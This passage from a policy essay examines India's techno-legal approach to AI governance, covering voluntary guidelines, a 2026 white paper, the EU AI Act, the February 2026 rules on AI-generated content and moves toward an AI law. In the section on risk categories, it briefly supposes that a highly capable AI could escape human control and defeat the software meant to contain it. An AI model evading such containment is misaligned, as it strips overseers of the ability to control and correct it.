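Some of the committee's other suggestions concern an AI system's behaviour instead of its data. It says people should be able to review or override decisions at critical points. Where software acts too fast for that, as in high-speed share trading, it suggests circuit breakers and other automatic limits. A circuit breaker works in trading because a computer can measure a sudden fall in prices as it happens, but there is no equivalent signal when a model misses a case of tuberculosis.

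Most of the new measures are voluntary.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and crime | Binding |
| Privacy technology, automated bias detection and other techno-legal tools | Voluntary; companies should "explore" them |
| Industry codes, technical standards and certification | Voluntary |
| Reports on the risks of a company's AI systems | Recommended, with no penalty attached |
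| Complaint procedures for people harmed by AI | The committee wants these made mandatory |
| Human oversight in sensitive sectors | The committee wants this required |

The last two need a law or a regulator's order to become binding, since the Guidelines themselves create no legal duties. The Press Information Bureau (2025) called the Guidelines "principle-based and not prescriptive" and said each sector's regulators remain responsible for enforcement. Binding rules on labelling AI-generated content came separately, through the Information Technology Act.

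The committee proposes encouraging companies through public certification, technical help, access to supervised trials and a preference among investors for responsible firms. It also says some voluntary measures may become compulsory as the industry matures.

iSPIRT's volunteers argue that regulators should require an outcome, such as privacy in training, and let developers decide how to achieve it, because technology changes too fast for regulators to require a particular technique. This is sensible, but without a shared protocol like UPI's, this approach looks a lot like statute-first regulation.

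### The January 2026 white paper

The Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, which advises the government on science and technology, released *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework* on 23 January 2026. According to the law firm AMLEGALS's summary, *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance”*, the paper defines a techno-legal framework in the usual way, as legal rules built into an AI system's design from the start.

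The white paper covers five stages of an AI system's life: collecting data, protecting it, training the model, using the model safely, and running trustworthy agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user. Its controls roughly match these stages. It relies on DEPA to give access to data by consent during collection. For protection and training, it promotes differential privacy and homomorphic encryption, a method of calculating with data that stays encrypted. Once a model is producing content, hidden cryptographic records of origin could help people identify deepfakes.

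The agent stage is the hardest to govern in this way. The white paper asks for automated checks and audit trails throughout. A log could show that an agent had permission to make a payment, but not whether the payment was a good idea, and it would usually help only after the money had gone.

Vision IAS's *White Paper on ‘Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework’* (2026) notes that the white paper also promotes machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a model, and synthetic data, which imitates real records. iSPIRT, which usually supports the techno-legal approach, calls unlearning an unsolved problem unless the developer retrains the whole model. A rule that depended on unlearning would be hard to enforce in code today.

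Several bodies would support the controls. Companies would set up their own techno-legal teams. An AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, would coordinate ministries, with advice from a committee of technology and policy experts. The AI Safety Institute would test systems, and a national database would collect reports of failures, biased results and security breaches.

The database may be the most useful of these for catching problems that coded rules miss. In the tuberculosis example, the hospitals' logs would show a valid contract and a properly spent budget, while a doctor's report could reveal that the model was failing children. The committee behind the Guidelines wanted organisations to be able to report such incidents without fear of penalties. That should bring in more reports, though a company worried about its reputation could still decide not to report.

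The white paper describes several trade-offs. Privacy protection can make a model less accurate or less inclusive. According to the Independent Directors Databank (2026), fairness can conflict with data minimisation, the principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary. For example, a bank that wants to know whether its lending model discriminates by caste needs data on caste, which it might otherwise avoid collecting. Software can apply either principle, but people have to decide which takes priority when they conflict.

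The white paper also distinguishes AI users from AI subjects. If a welfare office uses a model to decide who gets a pension, the official is the user and the applicant is the subject. The paper calls for specific protection for subjects, who may not have agreed to the system or even know about it. A consent record does little for such an applicant. Like a person whose fingerprint check fails at a ration shop, she mainly needs someone with the power to correct the decision.

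Like the Guidelines, the white paper does not propose a separate AI law. It relies on existing law and on controls inside AI systems (Bansal, 2026, *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law*). For industry, it favours self-regulation, with transparency reports and incentives for responsible conduct, according to New Kerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety*. A company that ignored the white paper's advice would face a penalty only if it also broke an existing law or a regulator's rule.

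The government may go further. On 8 October 2026, the minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said a consultation paper on AI would appear within a month. On 6 December it was still delayed, with MeitY citing developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

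## Can building in safeguards replace an AI law?

Built-in safeguards can do some of the routine checking that an AI law would otherwise leave to inspectors. But they work only on companies that use them, and a company with something to hide has good reason to avoid them. It takes a law or a regulator's order to make companies use the safeguards and to compensate people the safeguards fail to protect.

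### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known example of statute-first AI regulation. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, and treats software that ranks job applicants, for example, as high-risk. It gives different duties to the companies that develop a system and the organisations that use it.

Once the high-risk rules apply, both the seller and the employer will have duties, even if the seller is based outside Europe. A company selling the same software in India has no AI-specific duty to test it for bias. The techno-legal tools in the government's Guidelines are voluntary, and hiring software can work without connecting to Aadhaar, UPI or DEPA.

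The European seller will have to test its software, document the results and, for most high-risk uses, certify its own compliance. National authorities can demand the records and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but this works only if they have enough staff to check. A rule written into software can stop a breach immediately, as when a bank's system rejects a request for statements outside the agreed dates. However, the software can stop only the breaches it can detect, and it would struggle to detect an unfair ranking.

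A rejected applicant in Europe can complain to an authority and, for many high-risk decisions, ask the employer to explain the AI's role. The Act gives her no right to compensation, so she must sue for it under other laws, such as those against discrimination. An Indian applicant can also sue under existing discrimination laws but has no comparable right to an explanation, so Europe does have an advantage, though a smaller one than its reputation suggests.

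Europe does worst on speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the main high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before they were due, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force and postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses such as hiring, so job applicants will have waited more than six years from the proposal for protection. The operator of UPI can change a payment rule far faster.

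The postponement was partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. India would have the same difficulty, since software cannot check a hiring tool for bias until someone has defined bias precisely enough to measure. The Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, which is a techno-legal measure. The two approaches therefore differ mainly in whether a law makes companies adopt the technology.

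### The shortage of judges and auditors

The best argument for relying on code is that India could not enforce an AI law by ordinary means. iSPIRT's volunteers point out that India, with 1.4 billion people, lacks the thousands of judges it would need to decide cases of AI harm and the auditors to check compliance. They argue that without automatic enforcement, companies will train on data they have no right to use because nobody can detect it at scale, and that the first to suffer will be people who cannot afford a lawyer or navigate the bureaucracy.

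Recent court cases give this argument some support. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts containing deepfakes and altered images of a member of parliament (Nadkarni, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, 2026). In August the Bombay High Court did the same for a government minister and asked why victims of plainly abusive material had to go to court at all (Nadkarni, in a later column of the same name). Going to court is harder for most people because they lack a politician's access to lawyers.

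iSPIRT's volunteers also argue from uncertainty. When people know how an activity can go wrong, they suggest, law can do 80% of the work and technology 20%. Nobody can list all the ways AI might fail, so they would reverse the proportions, start with basic controls and improve the software as failures come to light. The percentages are illustrative, and the volunteers offer no measurements behind them.

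The shortage of judges and auditors is a good reason to automate any check that software does well. No team of auditors could inspect every transfer of hospital records. The argument from uncertainty is weaker, because software checks for failures that someone has already described. A doctor, a rejected applicant or an investigator first has to report a new kind of failure to the programmers. A country with few investigators would be slow to find such failures, even if it could update the code quickly.

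### Does AI resemble UPI?

UPI's rules bind payment apps because an app that ignores them cannot move a customer's money. iSPIRT gives a similar example from the web. A website proves its identity with a digital certificate, and Chrome and Apple require certificates issued after 2018 to appear in public logs that nobody can secretly alter. A false certificate must therefore appear in those logs, or browsers will reject it.

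This coded rule works worldwide, but it depends on most people reaching websites through a few browsers. AI has no equivalent gateway. Officials quoted in Telecom Live's *Govt set to revamp IndiaAI Mission, higher outlay under discussion* said tens of thousands of open-source models were already available globally. A fraudster can download one, run it on his own computer and produce a fake video of a bank manager without using an Indian system.

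UPI also checks things that have definite answers, such as whether a PIN is correct. Discrimination is harder to check. iSPIRT's volunteers suggest that a clean room could compare the mix of people in a dataset with a standard set by regulators and correct any bias it found. Suppose a company trains a hiring model on 10,000 past applications, half of them from women, and its recruiters had hired 30% of the men but only 15% of the women. The dataset would pass a check for equal numbers of men and women, but the model may well learn to prefer men.

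A better check would compare the hiring rates. Someone would then have to decide how much of the gap came from prejudice rather than differences in experience, and how large a gap the law should allow.

False statements raise a similar problem. Nadkarni reports that on 2 July 2026 India's Supreme Court set aside the orders of two tribunals that had relied on precedents invented by AI. Software could easily have checked whether the cited cases existed, but it would have been much less reliable at judging whether a real case supported a lawyer's argument.

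iSPIRT's volunteers accept part of this. They concede that current technology may be unable to enforce limits on how AI systems use data in advance, but think software could detect violations afterwards, which they call "challenging but doable". Even if they are right, someone would still need the power to punish the violation.

### Gateways the government controls

A supporter of the techno-legal approach could reply that India doesn't need one gateway for all AI, because it could attach conditions to things developers want from the state.

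Public data is the most obvious of these. A hospital could release scans only through a clean room, so any company that wanted them would have to accept the coded rules. Computing power is another. By late July 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million hours on AI processors for 237 projects, according to Nadkarni. The government's Digital India website reports 12 companies developing large models on 38,000 processors at 65 rupees an hour. The government could require these companies to keep logs or submit to safety tests in return.

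Government purchasing rules might reach further. Ministries have submitted about 762 suggestions for using AI, so the government could become a very large customer. An activist interviewed by Mohanty and Sahu wanted these rules reviewed because government AI is especially likely to affect people's legal rights. A rule could, for example, stop a welfare office from buying software that keeps no record of why it rejected a claim.

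In regulated industries, a regulator can already require safeguards for the models that companies use. In June 2026, for example, the Reserve Bank of India published draft guidance on the risks of the models that banks use, including those they buy from other companies.

Together these measures could cover much of the AI used in lending, health care and public services, where mistakes do serious damage. They would not cover a fraudster using a downloaded model, or a company that has its own data and computers and sells only to private customers. They also depend on contracts and regulators' powers, so they are better described as giving code legal force than as replacing law.

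### Five kinds of AI risk

In their November 2024 paper, Mohanty and Sahu identified five categories of risk that matter most for regulation in India. Software could help with each, though to very different degrees.

| Risk | What software could do | What it would leave to people |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as deepfakes | Label content from mainstream AI tools | Finding and punishing people who use unlabelled tools |
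| Discrimination | Flag missing groups and unequal results | Deciding whether a difference is unfair |
| Transparency failures | Record which model and data a company used | Deciding what companies must disclose, and to whom |
| Systemic risk, such as many banks relying on one model | Count the banks that use each supplier, if they report it | Making banks keep an alternative |
| Loss of control over autonomous systems | Limit an AI agent's spending and permissions | Deciding which actions to allow, and stopping harmful ones that pass the checks |

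Software is most useful for transparency, because computers are good at recording events. It helps least with systemic risk, because every bank's system could follow every rule while all of them depended on the same faulty model.

Mohanty and Sahu saw "no pressing need" to regulate existential threats from AI at that stage, though they included loss of control in their list of risk categories and thought it could threaten national security and public safety. Official concern about advanced models has grown since then. In early June 2026, according to Nadkarni, the Reserve Bank gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of their exposure to cyber risks from the most capable AI. Built-in limits may be least dependable against the most capable systems, since an AI that could escape human control might defeat the software meant to contain it.

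### Enforceable rights and state power

Critics of India's approach have focused on what happens to people after something goes wrong. In *India’s New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, an article for the website Tech Policy Press, Sinha (2025) complains that the Guidelines offer little on accountability or liability. He argues that the government has singled out deepfakes, a politically sensitive issue, for regulation while leaving facial recognition in public services largely alone.

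The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington think tank, and the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, published a longer critique in February 2026. *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026) objects that the government's techno-legal white paper recommends no statutory duties. Under the white paper's proposals, regulators would give guidance, hear grievances and decide complaints. The two groups argue that this approach contradicts the white paper's promise to prevent harm and leaves it to the people hurt by AI systems to challenge them.

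A rejected job applicant, for instance, may never learn that software ranked her. If she finds out, she must get evidence of discrimination from a company that doesn't have to disclose any. A court must then decide whether to blame the employer for careless supervision or the developer for a biased product.

Defenders of the present approach can reply that discrimination in hiring is already illegal, and that iSPIRT's proposed logs would help show who was responsible. The logs could make her case much easier to prove, but only if she had a legal right to see them and the employer had a legal duty to keep them.

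Another objection is that a new law might change little in practice. The DPDP Act was passed in 2023, but its Data Protection Board still had no members in mid-November 2026. This is a serious reason not to expect much from a statute alone, but it doesn't show that voluntary tools would do better, since a company can ignore them without even a theoretical risk of punishment.

The critics' other concern is the government's own use of AI. The chief minister of the state of Maharashtra announced a tool that would analyse speech to help police identify suspected illegal immigrants from Bangladesh. He said it was 60% accurate and would reach 100% within months. Linguists doubt that such a tool can work, because people on both sides of the border speak overlapping dialects of Bengali. An audit trail built into the tool could show which officer had used it and on whom, but a citizen it wrongly flagged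 would still need a hearing before anyone detained or deported her.

iSPIRT's volunteers reply that secure tracking need not create a surveillance state. Aadhaar can already give each agency a different token for the same person, which makes it harder for agencies to combine their records. iSPIRT's proposed AI logs, which leave out the content, would work on the same principle. These are useful protections against companies and outsiders. The volunteers acknowledge, however, that powerful people who bypass the access checks could still use the data for surveillance. Preventing that requires limits on the government itself, which independent courts or regulators would have to enforce.

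### The February 2026 rules on AI-generated content

India already has one binding set of AI rules that combines law and code. On 10 February 2026 MeitY amended the rules for online platforms under the Information Technology Act, and the changes took effect ten days later. They cover realistic audio, images and video that people could mistake for a real person or event.

Platforms that let people make or share such content must label it prominently. Where technically feasible, they must also embed permanent metadata, including an identifier for the service that created it, and prevent users from removing either. Large social media companies must ask users whether an upload is AI-generated and use technical tools to check the answer. Platforms must disable unlawful content within three hours of a court or government order.

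A platform that fails to comply can lose its safe harbour for what its users post. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*, a law firm's guide, describes this as indirect enforcement by MeitY. This partly solves the gateway problem, because even a fraudster who makes a video privately usually needs a large platform to spread it. But if the fraudster's tool adds no label, the platform has to detect the fake itself.

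The Center for the Study of Organized Hate and the Internet Freedom Foundation object that the three-hour limit encourages platforms to delete lawful posts as a precaution. They also note that the rules do not explicitly exempt satire, art or journalism, and that platforms may have to identify a user to the authorities without a judge's order. In the government's favour, MeitY narrowed the definition after consulting on a draft, and exempted routine editing. A short deadline also matters to people shown in fake intimate images that are spreading, but neither this nor MeitY's changes answer the objection about identifying users without a judge's order.

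The critics want binding duties on AI companies but oppose much of this binding rule. These positions are consistent, because a law can give officials too much power or citizens too little protection. The episode also weakens the claim that written rules are always slow, since MeitY published its draft in October 2025 and had enforceable rules four months later.

### India's move towards an AI law

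In December 2025, the government still preferred to rely on existing laws wherever possible. On 11 June 2026, Vaishnaw told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new AI law because the world had changed so much since the Information Technology Act of 2000. S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, was more cautious. He said existing laws had dealt with the first problems but India might need a dedicated AI law as the risks developed (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 9 July, he said the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting, Nadkarni reports.

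One reason to legislate is that chatbot companies are unsure of their liability. In Parliament that summer, a member asked whether chatbots count as "intermediaries", the legal category of online services that can claim safe harbour. A junior minister answered that it depended on the service and what the AI system did. This uncertainty also matters for the February rules, which rely on the threat of losing safe harbour.

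Vaishnaw returned to the techno-legal approach when he announced the consultation paper on 8 October. He said legislation alone could not govern AI and that "we have to bring a techno-legal solution", according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He expected industry to take the main responsibility for managing the risks and wanted the paper to focus on safety. The paper would be the basis for a techno-legal framework for regulating AI, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026).

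On 23 October he said AI's risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law, and that the paper would appear in the coming weeks (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, 2026). His October statements are compatible with each other if he wants a law that requires technical measures, as the February rules do, but they are hard to reconcile with the position in the January white paper that India could manage without a separate AI law.

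On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported the paper's delay and noted global concerns over AI and encryption. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so there is no evidence that the weaknesses affect India's systems. But UPI's PIN checks, the signed consent records and the clean rooms all depend on cryptography. A government that enforces its rules in code therefore needs to be able to replace that cryptography quickly if AI breaks it.
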